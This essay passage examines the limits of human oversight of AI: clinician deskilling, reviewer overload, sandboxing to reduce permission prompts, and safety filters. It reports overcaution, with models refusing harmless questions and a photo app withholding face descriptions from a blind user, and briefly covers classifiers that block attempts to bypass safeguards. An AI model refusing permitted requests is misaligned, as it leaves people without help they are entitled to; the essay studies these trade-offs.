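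People may also lose the skills they need to take over from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there started using it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. The study covered 1,443 examinations and compared different patients at different times, so other changes at the centres may have contributed to the drop.

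Such a loss could go unnoticed for a long time. If the reviewers' accuracy in the deferral example fell from 90% to 84%, overall accuracy before the shift would fall by only 1.2 points, to 95.2%. The full drop would appear only when the system failed and people had to decide every case. Hospitals could guard against this by having doctors regularly work without AI, but the patients treated during those periods would not benefit from its help.

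### Too many cases to review

Deferral also assumes that reviewers have time for the cases. If a shift in the data makes a system less confident, so that it defers 40% of cases instead of 20%, the same reviewers have half as long for each and may hardly look at them. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of computerised drug safety warnings. Many of those warnings were irrelevant, so ignoring them was often reasonable, but the habit makes it easier to miss an important one.

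AI output can overload reviewers who never agreed to check it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used software project curl, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of the security reports the project had received that year were worthless and AI-generated. Only about 5% of all the reports had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. In January 2026, the project announced that it would stop paying rewards for reports, which also removes an incentive for honest researchers.

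For agents, a better solution may be to ask for permission less often. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code used to ask before many small steps, and the company worried that users would approve the requests without reading them. In 2025, Anthropic reported that confining the agent to a sandbox had reduced these requests by 84% in its own use. Users can then concentrate on the remaining requests, as long as the sandbox contains the actions the agent takes without approval.

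### Filters that refuse legitimate requests

Developers also protect people by training or instructing models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model can mistakenly refuse harmless ones. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. With its original instructions, Llama 2 completely refused 38% of them. Models have improved a lot since then, but Claude Opus 5.5 still refused some of the harmless questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

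When harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate filter can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, it would block 950 harmful ones and about 50,000 harmless ones. That many mistaken refusals may be acceptable to prevent help with a biological weapon, but not to prevent rude jokes.

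Better filters can ease the trade-off. In early 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. In automated tests, they reduced the success rate of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation.

An average refusal rate doesn't show which users are refused. In 2023, the *New York Times* reported on Jonathan Mosen, a blind man in New Zealand who used an early version of an AI app to describe photographs. The app then stopped describing people's faces, to protect their privacy. Mosen felt that he should have access to the same information as a sighted person. The filter worked as its designers intended, but blind users lost a great deal of information that sighted users could still see.

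### Stricter requirements for more autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous agents, since an unattended agent has no reviewer to catch its mistakes. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it leaves a trial environment, much as aircraft systems must be certified before they enter service.

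The argument depends on the reviewer catching mistakes. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had full authority over treatment, and wrong estimates still lowered their accuracy by 12 points. If users seldom disagree with a system that only gives advice, it may therefore need to be almost as reliable as one that acts alone. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

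Autonomy is only one factor in how much harm a failure does. Most of an unsupervised spam filter's mistakes are trivial, but a case missed by a sepsis alarm can be fatal, even though the alarm only advises. A requirement based on autonomy alone would be too strict for the filter and too lenient for the alarm.

Strict reliability requirements take many test runs to verify. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks, a developer needs about 3,000 representative test runs without a single failure. For one in 100,000, the number is about 300,000. The developer may have to repeat the tests after updating the model, and a distribution shift can make the results irrelevant. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that developers could optimise for the reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that good scores could be used to justify releasing a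 system too early.

Delaying the use of an imperfect system can also harm patients. Keeping the system out of the Thai eye clinics would have protected patients from its mistakes but left them with the long wait for a specialist. The fair comparison is with the care people would otherwise receive, which may be two experienced radiologists in Malmö or no specialist in a remote clinic.
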